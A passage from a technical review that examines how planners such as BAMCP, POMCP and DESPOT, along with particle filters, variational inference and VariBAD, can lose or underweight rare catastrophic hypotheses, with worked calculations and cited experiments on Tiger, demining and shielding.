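Other planners replace the rollout with a learned estimate of the final state's value. The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds such an estimate so that short plans still account for distant goals. In one test, a five-step horizon brought more reward than a one-step horizon and triggered the planner's safety override less often, while a nine-step horizon did no better than five in the end. But a value learned only from experience leaves out losses the agent has not yet suffered. If a machine has a one-in-a-hundred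 chance of exploding each time it runs, the agent has about a 60 per cent chance of running it 50 times without an explosion. The learned value would then include no loss from explosions. More simulations would not correct it, because they all end with the same estimate.

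## Can a simplified belief lose the hypothesis before planning starts?

A planner can only simulate dangers that its belief includes. It may still miss a catastrophe the agent considers possible because it runs too few simulations, searches in the wrong places or uses too short a horizon. More computation can usually correct these errors, but not an error in the belief itself. If an approximate belief gives zero weight to a tiger behind the right door, every simulation that opens that door returns +10, whether the planner runs 500 simulations or 5 million.

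Later evidence can't restore the hypothesis either, because Bayes' rule never raises a weight of zero. Suppose the agent has to listen five times before choosing a door, and hears the tiger on the right every time. An exact calculation raises the probability of a tiger on the right from 1 per cent to about 98 per cent. An agent whose belief had lost that hypothesis would still be certain that the right door was safe.

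### How particles disappear

Like POMCP, many planners store their belief as a set of particles, known as a particle filter. In BA-POMCP, Katt and colleagues give each of K particles a probability of 1/K, so a guess that occurs n times has a probability of n/K. With 1,000 particles, the smallest probability above zero is 0.001. If the filter starts with 1,000 independent draws from the prior, the chance that it contains no copy of a hypothesis with that probability is

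0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The chance of omitting the hypothesis follows the same formula as for a planner's simulations, but the omissions are spread differently across decisions. If a planner makes 1,000 new draws from the exact posterior for each decision, the draws omit the hypothesis 37 per cent of the time, so this is almost certain to happen at least once in 100 decisions. If the planner keeps the same 1,000 particles for every decision, the hypothesis is missing from all decisions in 37 per cent of runs and present for all of them in the other 63 per cent. When a single omission is fatal, the fixed set may therefore give an agent a better chance of surviving a long run.

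The fixed set does much worse when the agent receives a warning. Suppose a warning light is 1,000 times more likely to come on if the catastrophe hypothesis is true. When the light comes on, the exact probability of the hypothesis rises from 0.001 to 0.5. In 37 per cent of runs, the particle filter leaves the probability at zero.

Particles can also disappear later, when the filter replaces them after an observation. BA-POMCP refills its set as POMCP does, by simulating randomly chosen particles and keeping those whose simulated observation matches the real one. Other filters weight every particle by how well it predicted the observation, then draw a new set in proportion to the weights. Both methods draw with replacement, so they copy some particles several times and leave others out.

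Resampling can eliminate a hypothesis even if no evidence counts against it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 particles contain the catastrophe hypothesis, and every observation is equally likely under all hypotheses. The exact weight of the catastrophe hypothesis stays at 0.01. The resampled set also contains 10 such particles on average, but it might contain 7 or 13. The next resampling starts from that number, and if the number reaches zero, it stays there.

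| Resamplings | Probability that the hypothesis is gone | Average weight if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.017 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.056 |

These values are calculated by treating the number of copies of each particle as a Poisson variable. The weight averaged over all runs remains 0.01. After 100 resamplings, though, most agents have lost the catastrophic hypothesis, and the rest overestimate its weight more than fivefold.

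The ordinary Tiger problem partly hides this weakness. After the agent opens a door, the tiger's position is reset and each particle draws a new one, which can restore a hypothesis the filter had lost. In a BAMDP, the unknown model never changes, so a particle that contains a safe model always keeps that model. Experiments with changing hidden states may therefore make particle filters look more reliable than they would be in a BAMDP.

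Filters can also resample less often. *Observation Adaptation via Annealed Importance Resampling for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual rule, which is to resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, typically half the number of particles. The effective sample size is 1/Σw², where w is a particle's share of the total weight. If the observations carry no information, all the weights remain equal and the filter never resamples, so the losses in the table don't occur.

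But the agent is usually learning about something, such as its own position. Suppose each particle also contains a guess about that position, and an observation shows that most of these guesses are wrong. The filter then resamples, and the catastrophe hypothesis is lost if its few particles all happened to have the wrong position.

Even when one particle survives until the warning light comes on, it is a poor basis for planning. Its weight rises to about one half, the effective sample size drops from 1,000 to 4, and about 500 particles in the next set are copies of it. If the hypothesis includes a guess about where the danger is, all the copies contain the same guess. Zhang and colleagues call this loss of variety sample impoverishment.

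### Putting particles back

Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2019) show in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* how losing a hypothesis can affect an agent. They used the classical Tiger rewards of +10 and −100 and added seven irrelevant features to the state. The agent didn't know which of the eight features affected what it heard. Its prior gave each feature a 50 per cent chance of affecting the sound, so about half of its 1,024 particles initially contained the real link between the tiger's position and the sound.

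With an ordinary particle filter, the average return fell sharply after about 50 episodes. Most runs went well, but in some of them every remaining particle lacked the link to the tiger. The agent then had no reason to listen and opened doors at random, for an average return of −45. The planner's 4,096 simulations per decision couldn't help because none of them contained a model in which listening worked. This hypothesis started with half the weight, so one that starts with a hundredth is much more likely to be lost.

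As a remedy, Katt and colleagues propose occasionally generating new particles from the agent's whole history, which they call reinvigoration. The procedure takes a model from the current belief and samples a sequence of hidden states that could explain everything the agent has done and observed. It then proposes adding or removing a link in the model, accepts or rejects the change according to how well the new structure explains that sequence, and adds the result to the belief. With reinvigoration, the agent's belief approached the true model within 100 episodes.

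In a second test, an aircraft had to avoid a moving obstacle or lose 1,000 points, and the filter had only 128 particles. The agent with reinvigoration did better than one that knew the correct structure from the start but used ordinary filtering. Katt and colleagues attribute this to the new particles, which also gave a better estimate of how often the obstacle moved. But the obstacle moved half the time, so the test did not involve a rare danger.

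Reinvigoration takes computation, so their agent does it only when the accumulated log-likelihood of its observations falls below a threshold. Observations that the particles predict badly lower this number quickly, but a possible catastrophe may produce no such observations until it happens. If every remaining particle predicts with certainty that a machine will run safely, and it does, the log-likelihood stays at zero and the agent never reinvigorates its belief.

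When reinvigoration occurs, it may recover the hypothesis, but this is not guaranteed. A thousand new independent draws from the exact posterior would again miss a hypothesis of weight 0.001 in 37 per cent of cases.

Zhang and colleagues move existing particles instead. Their planner shifts the particles in small steps, through a series of intermediate distributions, from the states the transition model predicts towards those that best fit the latest observation. They criticise a method that only adjusts the number of particles, because it leaves the particles' values unchanged and can miss separate clusters of possible states. In a BAMDP, moving particles would recover a lost catastrophe hypothesis only if a move could turn a safe model into a dangerous one.

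### Samplers that never reach the danger

Markov chain Monte Carlo, which Guez and colleagues used for BAMCP's beliefs about the infinite grid, can fail to find a hypothesis in the first place. The sampler makes a small change to its current model, then accepts or rejects the change based on the probabilities of the old and new models. In the version that Katt and colleagues use, it always accepts a more probable model and accepts a less probable one with a chance equal to the new model's probability divided by the old one's. Over a long enough run, the sampler visits each model in proportion to its posterior weight.

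The run may have to be extremely long if the dangerous models are far from the ordinary ones. For example, an ordinary model with a weight of 0.99 and a catastrophe model with a weight of 0.01 might sit on either side of a model that fits the data so badly that its weight is one in a million. At each step, the sampler proposes moving left or right with equal probability. Starting from the ordinary model, it takes about 4 million steps on average to reach the catastrophe model, and then stays there for about 40,000.

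The catastrophe model's long-run share of the samples is therefore 1 per cent, as it should be. But a planner that starts at the ordinary model and takes 10,000 sampling steps has a more than 99 per cent chance of never sampling any other model. Its samples will then look as stable as they would if the ordinary model were the only one.

Katt and colleagues prove that their reinvigoration method converges to the true posterior, but only as the number of samples goes to infinity. To save time, they start the sampler from a model in the current belief and don't discard its early steps, assuming that this model is already near a peak of the posterior. If the filter has already lost the catastrophe hypothesis, that peak may be the wrong one. Starting several samplers in different places would help find other peaks, but if no sampler crosses between two peaks, the samples can't be used to estimate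 the posterior weight of each.

### A belief made of a dozen models

When the agent has to learn its models from data, the belief may contain only a few of them. In the offline version of BAMCP, Chen and colleagues train an ensemble of K neural networks on the same recorded data, each with different random starting values and a different order of examples. They treat the networks as independent draws from the distribution of possible models. Each network starts with a weight of 1/K, which Bayes' rule updates as the agent makes new observations.

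Their experiments used between 6 and 13 networks. If the networks were independent draws, a hypothesis with a probability of 0.01 would be missing from 94 per cent of ensembles of 6 and 88 per cent of ensembles of 13. If one of 12 networks did predict the catastrophe, the hypothesis would start with a weight of over 8 per cent, about eight times too high. The networks may well not be independent, though. If the data contain no catastrophes, nothing in the training pushes any network to predict one, so all 12 could easily predict that none will happen.

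Even a network that predicts the danger may soon lose its weight, because the belief update weights each network by how well it predicts every observation. Suppose this network is slightly worse at predicting ordinary events, and gives each real observation a probability 10 per cent lower than the other networks do. After 50 observations, its weight has fallen from 8 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, even though none of those observations concerned the danger. An exact posterior would also contain models that predict both ordinary events and the catastrophe well, and these would keep the danger in the belief.

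Adjusting the weights is still useful. Chen and colleagues found that it made predictions more accurate in ten of twelve simulated walking and running tasks. They also acknowledge that every network may predict poorly in some situations, so they lower the reward by a penalty that grows with the disagreement between the networks.

In Tiger, if eleven networks predicted +10 for opening the right door and one predicted −10,000, the standard deviation of their predictions would be about 2,800. Subtracting even a small fraction of that would make the agent more cautious. If all twelve predicted +10, the standard deviation and the penalty would both be zero. The penalty therefore protects the agent from dangers that at least one network predicts.

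In the experiments, removing the penalty lowered the planner's average score from 74.45 to 60.55, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The score fell from 76 to 27 in one task but rose from 97 to 104 in another. Planning with a learned ensemble can lead an agent to exploit errors in its models, but these tasks don't measure how the agent handles a rare catastrophe.

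This method searches only during training, and the finished agent follows a policy network. If the ensemble contained no danger, the policy would have learned to act as though none existed.

### An objective that leaves out the losses

Variational inference replaces the posterior p with a distribution q from a simpler family, such as the Gaussians (bell curves). It usually picks the q with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from p:

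KL(q‖p) = Σₘ q(m) · ln( q(m) / p(m) )

This is zero when q equals p, so variational inference loses nothing if the simple family contains the exact posterior. With only two possible models, as in Tiger, the family could easily represent both. If the family is too simple to fit the whole posterior, the approximation loses part of it.

Suppose p has a main component p₀ with weight 1 − w and a separate catastrophe component with weight w. If q copies the main component and leaves out the other, then wherever q is positive, p is equal to (1 − w) · q. Substituting this gives

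KL(q‖p) = Σₘ q(m) · ln( q(m) / [(1 − w) · q(m)] ) = −ln(1 − w)

For w = 0.01, the divergence is about 0.01. The formula doesn't include the catastrophe's loss, so raising the tiger's penalty from 10,000 to 10 million wouldn't change the divergence.

Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, describe an operator deciding whether to shut down a nuclear power plant. The posterior p for the plant's temperature has a large peak in the safe range and a small one near the meltdown temperature. Shutting down causes a moderate loss, and a meltdown causes a very large one. Fitting a Gaussian q to the posterior by minimising KL(q‖p) produces a narrow curve around the large peak that misses the small one completely.

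The reverse divergence, KL(p‖q), averages over p instead of q. It is infinite if q gives zero probability to something to which p gives positive probability, so minimising it can't drop a hypothesis altogether. If q is Gaussian, minimising it gives q the same mean and variance as p. In the power plant example, the resulting curve is wider but still underestimates the danger, and the operator leaves the plant running.

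A numerical example shows how far off both methods can be. Suppose 99 per cent of the posterior is a bell curve centred on the normal temperature and 1 per cent is the same curve shifted ten standard deviations higher, with the meltdown point halfway between the two centres.

| Belief | Probability of exceeding the meltdown point |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.01 |
| Gaussian that minimises KL(q‖p) | 0.0000003 |
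| Gaussian that minimises KL(p‖q) | 0.00026 |

The wide Gaussian has a KL(q‖p) of about 0.17, against 0.01 for the narrow one, because it puts probability between the peaks, at temperatures where the posterior has almost none. Standard variational inference therefore selects the narrow Gaussian. With the rewards from Tiger, the break-even probability is 0.001. An agent planning with either Gaussian would take the risk, although the true probability is ten times that.

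Unlike a particle filter, a Gaussian never assigns the danger a probability of exactly zero, so later evidence can still raise it. But if an observation were 1,000 times more likely above the meltdown point, the probability of danger would rise only to about 0.0003 under the narrow Gaussian, compared with 0.91 under the exact posterior.

### Fitting the belief to the decision

The rule of choosing the action with the highest expected utility assumes that the agent has the true posterior. With an approximation, as *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (2021) points out, the rule no longer guarantees the best decision. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues propose to judge an approximation by the decisions it leads to. They define its error as

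d(p‖q) = (expected loss of the action chosen using q) − (expected loss of the best action)

where p, the true posterior, determines both expected losses. In Tiger, an agent that drops the 1 per cent hypothesis opens the right door, which is about 93 points worse than listening twice before deciding. The divergence KL(q‖p) is only 0.01. If the tiger's penalty were 10 million, d would be about 100,000 and the divergence would still be 0.01.

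In the power plant example, a Gaussian that minimises d leads the operator to shut the plant down, though it may look nothing like the posterior. Since there are only two possible actions, infinitely many Gaussians lead to the right one, and all of them are equally good.

Minimising d directly requires the best action under the true posterior, which the agent could not compute. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues therefore offer a practical substitute, loss-EM. It turns each loss L into a positive utility M − L, where M is a constant larger than any possible loss. It then alternates between fitting q to the posterior multiplied by the utility of the current action, and choosing the best action given q.

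Multiplying the belief by utility can nearly eliminate a catastrophic hypothesis. Suppose the agent in Tiger can either open the right door or leave for a reward of 0, and M is 10,001. If the current choice is to open the door, the utility is 1 with the tiger behind it and 10,011 otherwise. The multiplication reduces the tiger's probability from one in a hundred to about one in a million, so the algorithm chooses to open the door again. If the algorithm starts with leaving, the utility is the same wherever the tiger is, so the tiger's probability stays at one in a hundred and the agent keeps choosing to leave. Starting with the cautious action would avoid the mistake in this case, but it wouldn't improve the belief. A very large M doesn't solve the problem either, because the utilities become nearly equal and loss-EM turns into ordinary variational inference.

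Morais and Pillow (2022), in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, tried several methods on another version of the reactor problem. Ordinary and loss-calibrated variational inference both left the reactor running. Expectation propagation, which builds up an approximation one piece of data at a time and more closely resembles minimising KL(p‖q), also left it running. Only their new method, which adds the utility to expectation propagation as if it were another piece of data, put enough probability on the second peak to shut the reactor down.

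They then compared the methods on simulated classification problems. They scored each method by its lost utility, on a scale from 0 for the best possible decisions to 1 for always choosing the wrong action. With the most unequal penalties, and test points from the same range as the training data, the results were:

| Method | Ordinary version | Loss-calibrated version |
|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.085 | 0.085 |
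| Expectation propagation | 0.0014 | 0.0018 |

None of the differences between the ordinary and loss-calibrated versions was statistically significant. Switching from variational inference to expectation propagation made far more difference than taking the losses into account. Even with the most unequal penalties in these tests, caution was the better choice only above a probability of about 5 per cent, roughly 50 times the break-even point in Tiger. The reactor example is therefore more relevant to rare catastrophes, but it is a single constructed case.

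Applying the idea to a Bayes-adaptive planner raises a further difficulty. The power plant operator makes one decision with known losses, but in a BAMDP the loss from an action depends on what the agent will do and learn afterwards. The agent would therefore need at least a rough plan before it could fit its belief to the decision.

### Training the belief and the policy together

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) avoids planning at decision time by training a belief and a policy in advance. It assumes that the designer can draw as many training tasks as needed from the prior. The agent practises on these tasks, and three neural networks learn from the results.

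1. The encoder reads the agent's history in the current task and summarises it as a Gaussian over a short list of numbers, called the latent variables. These stand for whatever distinguishes one task from another.
2. The decoder takes values of the latent variables and tries to predict the states and rewards of the whole task, including those still to come. Its errors show the encoder which features of the history matter.
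3. The policy receives the current state and the mean and variance of the Gaussian, and chooses an action.

The encoder and decoder learn by variational inference. The Gaussian starts each task with mean 0 and variance 1, and a KL term discourages large changes between steps unless they improve the predictions. The decoder is not needed after training. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the other two networks then stay fixed, so all learning within a new task consists of changes in the Gaussian.

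A Gaussian over latent variables is less restrictive than a Gaussian over temperatures, because the decoder can give any region of the latent space any meaning. For example, it could use values above 2.33 of one latent variable for tasks with the tiger on the right. The initial Gaussian puts 1 per cent of its probability there. After a reassuring observation, the encoder could lower the mean by about 0.6, which would reduce the probability of those tasks to the correct 0.18 per cent. So the Gaussian can represent a rare catastrophe, but whether it does depends on what the networks learn.

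Training rewards them for learning it, because it maximises the policy's average return over tasks drawn from the prior. The Bayes-optimal policy maximises the same average, so a catastrophe with a probability of 0.01 counts in proportion to that probability. Training can also cover far more cases than a planner can simulate between decisions. A million tasks drawn from the asymmetric Tiger prior would include about 10,000 with the tiger on the right, and in about 1,500 of those the first observation would be reassuring. A planner running 500 simulations often samples no such case.

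But the proportions are correct only on average. Zintgraf and colleagues train the policy on its most recent experience, while the encoder and decoder learn from a larger store of past tasks. If the policy has opened the right-hand door in its recent tasks without meeting the tiger, training on them will tend to make it open that door more often. Clipping large penalties to make training more stable would be worse. If the designer capped the tiger's penalty at 100, opening the door immediately would have a positive expected reward, and the policy would learn to open it because that would be the correct choice under the capped penalty.

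A still rarer catastrophe may not occur in training at all. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each task, there is a 37 per cent chance that a million training tasks will contain no example of it. The networks would then have no experience from which to learn what a warning means or how to respond to one.

Zintgraf and colleagues compared VariBAD with the Bayes-optimal policy in a 5 × 5 grid, where the agent had to find a hidden goal. It received +1 per step at the goal and −0.1 elsewhere, and returned to the start after each 15-step episode. Averaged over 20 training runs, VariBAD came close to the Bayes-optimal policy. From the third episode on, it matched an agent that knew the goal's position, while Thompson sampling took six episodes to do so. The possible goal cells were equally likely, so each hypothesis had a probability of at least 4 per cent, and the worst outcome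 was a few wasted steps. The result shows that a trained agent can learn to search efficiently under uncertainty, but it provides very little evidence about how such an agent handles a rare, disastrous hypothesis.

VariBAD was also tested on simulated robots, where it earned more reward in the first episode than most of the other methods. Two of these environments had only two tasks, running forwards and running backwards.

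Zintgraf and colleagues expect that, on tasks unlike those in training, the encoder will make incorrect inferences and the policy won't have learned how to respond to the unfamiliar beliefs. They suggest that large errors in the decoder's predictions could be a sign of this, and that the agent could then be trained further. Such errors might appear in time if the danger gives some warning, but they will appear too late if the first surprising observation is the catastrophe itself.

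## What have experiments with rare catastrophes found?

The failure rates given so far for the Tiger problem are calculated, but Luo and colleagues measured planners' performance on its asymmetric version, where the tiger is behind the right door only 1 per cent of the time, and on several larger problems. In all of them, the agent knows the rules but can't see the state, so the hidden state takes the place of an unknown model.

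### Four planners with one second per decision

One of the four planners was POMCP, the tree search from which BAMCP took root sampling. Another was DESPOT, which plans with a fixed set of sampled scenarios. DESPOT keeps upper and lower bounds on each node's value and extends the most promising path until the bounds at the root nearly meet or time runs out, so it rarely builds its whole tree.

The other two planners were versions of DESPOT with importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often than their probability implies and gives them less weight to compensate. One version also rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Luo and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations of each task in advance to find out which states to draw more often. In Tiger, these two planners put the tiger on the right in 60 per cent of their scenarios.

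Each planner had one second per decision. In the tasks below, the three DESPOT planners used 500 scenarios, and Luo and colleagues tuned POMCP's exploration constant to its best value. The table gives average discounted returns.

| Planner | Asymmetric Tiger | Collision avoidance | Demining | RockSample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMCP | −5.60 | −4.19 | −17.11 | 15.32 |
| DESPOT | −2.20 | −1.05 | −11.09 | 18.37 |
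| Importance sampling | 3.70 | −0.87 | −3.45 | 18.30 |
| Importance sampling, rescaled weights | 3.75 | −0.44 | −3.69 | 18.68 |

In Tiger, DESPOT's result has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so its shortfall of nearly 6 points is not due to chance. DESPOT's failure to sample the tiger behind the door it opens can explain almost all of the shortfall. If a trial ends when the agent opens a door, γ is 0.95, and DESPOT opens the right door whenever none of its 500 scenarios has the tiger behind it, its average return should be about −2.8, close to the measured −2.20. The best policy under the same assumptions listens until it has heard three more reassuring sounds than alarming ones, and returns about 3.7, as the importance-sampled planners did. By this calculation, DESPOT meets the tiger in about one trial in 1,000, and the best policy in about one in 18,000.

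Luo and colleagues also varied the number of scenarios and compared the results with an optimal policy computed in advance. Both importance-sampled versions were near-optimal with 32 scenarios, while DESPOT was not near-optimal even with 500. By the calculation above, DESPOT's return with 32 scenarios would be about −73, because it would usually open the door at once.

POMCP did worse than DESPOT, but a shortage of tiger draws may not be the main reason. In *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021) ran POMCP on the ordinary Tiger problem with about 33,000 particles in less than a tenth of a second on average. Both groups adapted the same published program, so one second should allow far more than the 459 draws needed to include the tiger 99 per cent of the time when sampling from the prior. POMCP also trailed DESPOT in RockSample,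 which has no rare catastrophe. Some of its shortfall in Tiger may therefore come from other errors, such as averaging good and bad later choices together. Comparing DESPOT with its importance-sampled versions is more informative because they differ only in how they sample.

In the ordinary Tiger problem, this difference disappears because the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door and the penalty is the same on both sides. The best sampling distribution is 50–50, which DESPOT already uses. Even 32 scenarios would almost always include several with the tiger on each side. A planner can therefore do very well on the standard version and still miss the tiger in the asymmetric one.

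### Aircraft, mines and pedestrians

In the collision-avoidance task, an aircraft crosses a grid 30 columns wide while an obstacle moves randomly up and down the far edge. The penalty is 1 for changing course and 1,000 for a collision. The differences in return look small partly because collisions come late. At γ = 0.95, a collision 29 steps away lowers the return by only about 226 points, so a gap of 0.6 points could represent nearly three collisions per 1,000 flights. The version with rescaled weights was clearly better than DESPOT, but the other version's advantage was within the margin of error.

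Demining more closely resembles planning with an unknown model, because the mines never move and each possible map of the minefield is in effect a separate model of where it is safe to walk. A robot searches a field of 100 cells, each with a 5 per cent chance of containing a mine, using a sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time. If the robot steps on a mine, it loses 1,000 points and the task ends.

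After one reading that a cell is clear, the chance of a mine there is still about 0.6 per cent, for an expected loss of nearly 6 points. Among 500 scenarios drawn from the exact belief, about three would have a mine in that cell, and 5 per cent of such batches would have none. After two clear readings, 72 per cent of batches would have none, but the expected loss is then below 1 point. As in Tiger, the planner is most likely to lose points when the danger is hard to sample but still worth avoiding. Luo and colleagues found that importance sampling improved the return by reducing the number of explosions.

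Choosing which events to sample more often was not always easy. In Pocman, a maze game with hidden ghosts, Luo and colleagues made the ghosts chase the agent more often in the sampled scenarios. This gave a return of 317.0, no better than DESPOT's 317.9, while weights learned from simulations raised the return to 326.9.

Luo and colleagues later tested DESPOT on a single-seat autonomous vehicle that drove among pedestrians on a university campus. In one staged scene, a pedestrian walked toward a shop and then turned toward a garage. Before the turn, DESPOT had almost no scenarios in which the pedestrian was going to the garage, so it accelerated and then had to make an emergency stop. With importance sampling, the vehicle held its speed and then slowed in time.

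One staged scene is weak evidence because nobody can repeat it exactly, so Luo and colleagues simulated 15,000 drives with each planner, with six pedestrians in each drive. The collision rate was nearly four times lower with importance sampling than with DESPOT, and the vehicle took about as long to reach its goal, so most of DESPOT's collisions were avoidable. Raising the penalty for a collision hardly reduced the collision rate. This would be expected if the planner was missing the dangerous scenarios, because a higher penalty makes no difference in a batch of sampled scenarios where no collision occurs.

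### What a poor exploration constant does

Kim and colleagues studied how search rules handle rare losses. On their two-armed bandit, they ran UCB1, the bandit rule behind UCT, with an exploration constant of 50 or 400. With a constant of 50, UCB1 worked well when neither arm could lose 1,000 points. But in the hardest version, where each arm has a 10 per cent chance of losing that much, it picked the better arm only about 60 per cent of the time, even over 10,000 plays.

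UCB1 fails here because it overreacts to the catastrophe. If an arm loses 1,000 on its first pull, its average is −1,000, and after 10,000 plays its exploration bonus is only about 152. UCB1 therefore stops choosing that arm and plays the other one, whether or not the other one is better. A planner that ignored the catastrophe would choose correctly, because both arms carry the same danger and the better one has smaller ordinary losses.

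When only one arm could lose 1,000 points, with a probability of 10 per cent, that risk made the arm worse on average in every setting Kim and colleagues tried. This is more like the choice in Tiger. UCB1 with a small constant did well in many of these cases, because a loss that common soon turns up when the algorithm tries an arm that otherwise looks good.

Kim and colleagues proposed two other rules. Adaptive UCB switches between a small and a large exploration constant according to which has brought better returns. Mixture Thompson sampling estimates the frequency and size of catastrophic losses separately from those of ordinary rewards, then draws a plausible average for each action and picks the highest. (Here Thompson sampling chooses which action to simulate next and not which one to take in the real world.)

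They tested these rules in a minefield where a rover crosses a grid of 35 cells. About 10 per cent of the cells contain a mine, which explodes with a probability of up to 10 per cent when the rover enters the cell. The rover loses 10,000 points in an explosion and between 10 and 110 points on average in an ordinary move. With an exploration constant of 100, UCT's returns stayed far from optimal even with many simulations. The other rules, including UCT with a constant of 10,000, had much smaller errors that were similar to one another. The two new rules had the greatest advantage when there were few simulations.

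In the last test, POMCP had to reroute an unmanned aircraft that had lost its GPS signal while four others were flying nearby. The aircraft earned 100 points for each waypoint it passed, and lost half a point per step and 10,000 points for coming too close to another aircraft. The table compares returns over 100 random scenarios, with 100 runs of each. The last column gives the further gain from splitting, which copies simulations as they approach a danger so that more of them reach it.

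| Search rule | Return relative to the average of all rules | Gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1, constant 100 | −72% | 7% |
| UCB1, constant 10,000 | +17% | 8% |
| UCB1, tuned constant | +18% | not reported |
| Adaptive UCB | +24% | 16% |
| Thompson sampling | −15% | 2% |
| Mixture Thompson sampling | +28% | 12% |

Splitting improved every rule that Kim and colleagues combined it with, which suggests that the ordinary search was estimating the risk of collision from too few dangerous simulations. But they report returns, not how often the aircraft came too close to each other. A low return could mean that the planner took too many risks or that it gave up waypoints to avoid dangers it had overestimated. These results therefore show that rare losses make POMCP's choices worse, but not whether they make it take too many risks or too few.

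### Unexpected and unsafe decisions by POMCP

Mazzi and colleagues deliberately set POMCP's exploration constant too low in the ordinary Tiger problem, where the correct value is 110, the difference between the best and worst rewards. They also tested a shield, which blocks actions that break a rule. An expert supplies the rule's general form, such as "open a door only when confident enough", and a program works out the confidence threshold from the planner's recorded decisions. *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2020) uses rules of this kind to find odd decisions after they are made, and reports that this worked better than standard anomaly detection methods.

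| Exploration constant | Return without shield | Return with shield | Decisions changed in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0 |
| 80 | 3.59 | 3.70 | 4 |
| 60 | 3.09 | 3.70 | 121 |
| 40 | −4.17 | 3.70 | 647 |

With the correct exploration constant, POMCP made the same decisions as an exact solution. With a constant of 40, it often opened a door without listening. In Kim and colleagues' bandit, too small a constant made the search abandon a good arm after one bad result. The search may abandon listening in Tiger for a similar reason. If the first few simulations of listening end with a bad choice of door, listening gets a low estimated value, and a small exploration bonus doesn't bring the search back to it. The agent would then open a door without listening because the search had undervalued listening.

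The most relevant result from Mazzi and colleagues comes from a second task, in which the exploration constant was correct. A robot travels along a path whose segments may be clear or lightly or heavily obstructed. Higher speeds earn more reward but make a collision more likely. The shield changed only 7 of about 3,500 decisions, yet the average return rose from 24.7 to 26.0, a statistically significant gain. Over 100 runs, that amounts to about 19 points for each changed decision. Mazzi and colleagues attribute these mistakes to simulations that poorly estimated the risk of full speed. Even with about 33,000 particles, POMCP occasionally took a risk that lowered its expected return. However, the danger was not especially rare, since every move at full speed carries some risk of collision.

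Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) found more serious failures in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*. They gave POMCP 40,000 simulations per decision in nine models of a robot that had to reach a goal without entering unsafe states. The robot entered unsafe states in all nine models, but never did so when they added a shield that blocked every action that might lead to one. Some versions of the shield took too long to compute for the larger models.

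Not all of these unsafe decisions were planning errors. In the obstacle task, the robot earned 1,000 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for each step and only 5 for a collision. A move with a 20 per cent chance of hitting an obstacle therefore added an expected loss of 1 point, the same as one extra step, so an exact planner could accept that risk to save two steps. The unshielded robot earned more than the best shielded version in two of the three obstacle grids and came within 9 points of it in the third.

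In the largest refuelling task, the unshielded robot averaged 192 unsafe states per run and a return of −199, while the best shielded version earned 934. The unshielded robot had apparently run out of energy and remained stranded. The rewards can't explain this result, because a correct calculation would have favoured the much better plan that was available. But running out of energy is a predictable result of moving without refuelling, so the search seems more likely to have failed to find a long plan than to have missed a rare event.

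*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) changes the planner's objective as well as its search. It describes two tree searches that store a distribution of returns for each action instead of a single average. The planner then maximises conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction of outcomes. The paper reports fewer catastrophic outcomes in problems where CVaR and average return favour different actions. In such problems, an exact planner that maximised average return would also accept more risk than one that maximised CVaR, so the improvement isn't evidence that ordinary tree search had given the catastrophe too little weight.

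### What is missing is a test of BAMCP

None of these experiments used BAMCP, and no published study appears to have tested it with a rare, very large loss in its prior. The POMCP and DESPOT results are still relevant, because drawing a hidden state and drawing an unknown model miss rare cases at the same rate. These results are most relevant where the hidden state never changes, as in demining. In the collision-avoidance task and the driving simulations, much of the danger comes from what an obstacle or a pedestrian will do next, and a planner can't remove that uncertainty by learning a fixed fact about the world.

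The experiments also leave out some difficulties of an unknown environment. Researchers built the dangers into the simulators by hand, with the correct probabilities, so the planners never had to work out that a catastrophe was possible. An agent with a poor prior could do much worse. But the planners were also given little computation, and at a prior of 0.01 a faster computer could remove most of DESPOT's shortfall in Tiger. Doing the same for a hypothesis a hundred times rarer would take a hundred times as many scenarios.

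BAMCP's own benchmarks can't show whether it underweights rare catastrophes. Guez and colleagues tested it on the nine-state Double-loop problem, two grids with a single rewarding cell, a maze with flags to collect and an infinite grid where each cell contains a reward of 1 or nothing. BAMCP earned more than the other planners on the first four, with 965 points in the maze against 671 for SBOSS, the next best of the planners that Guez and colleagues ran themselves. But none of these problems has a negative reward, and the worst an agent can do is waste time. The priors give some probability to states that are very hard to leave, but the real environments contain no such traps, so a planner that ignored that possibility would have lost nothing.

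The mushroom task comes closest to a test with real losses. Guez and colleagues found that Thompson sampling, with the same statistical model as BAMCP and no initial examples, did not match BAMCP's positive return. Its return was also lower when both methods were given some labelled mushrooms at the start. They suspect that Thompson sampling was too optimistic, which is consistent with the way it acts on a single sampled model.

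However, the danger in this task is common, because 48 per cent of the mushrooms are poisonous. Eating one breaks even on average when the chance of poison is 25 per cent. At that probability, only about one in 10,000 batches of 32 draws would miss the poison. The task therefore tests whether an agent can learn which risks to take, but it hardly tests whether the agent's samples include those risks.

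A small problem would be enough for a direct test. If the tiger never moved and the penalty for meeting it were 100,000, opening the right-hand door would break even when the probability of the tiger being behind it was about 0.002. An agent with a prior of 0.01 that the tiger is there should then listen first. Researchers could run BAMCP on this problem with different numbers of simulations and compare its choices with the exact solution.

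## Is the fault in the approximation or in maximising expected value?

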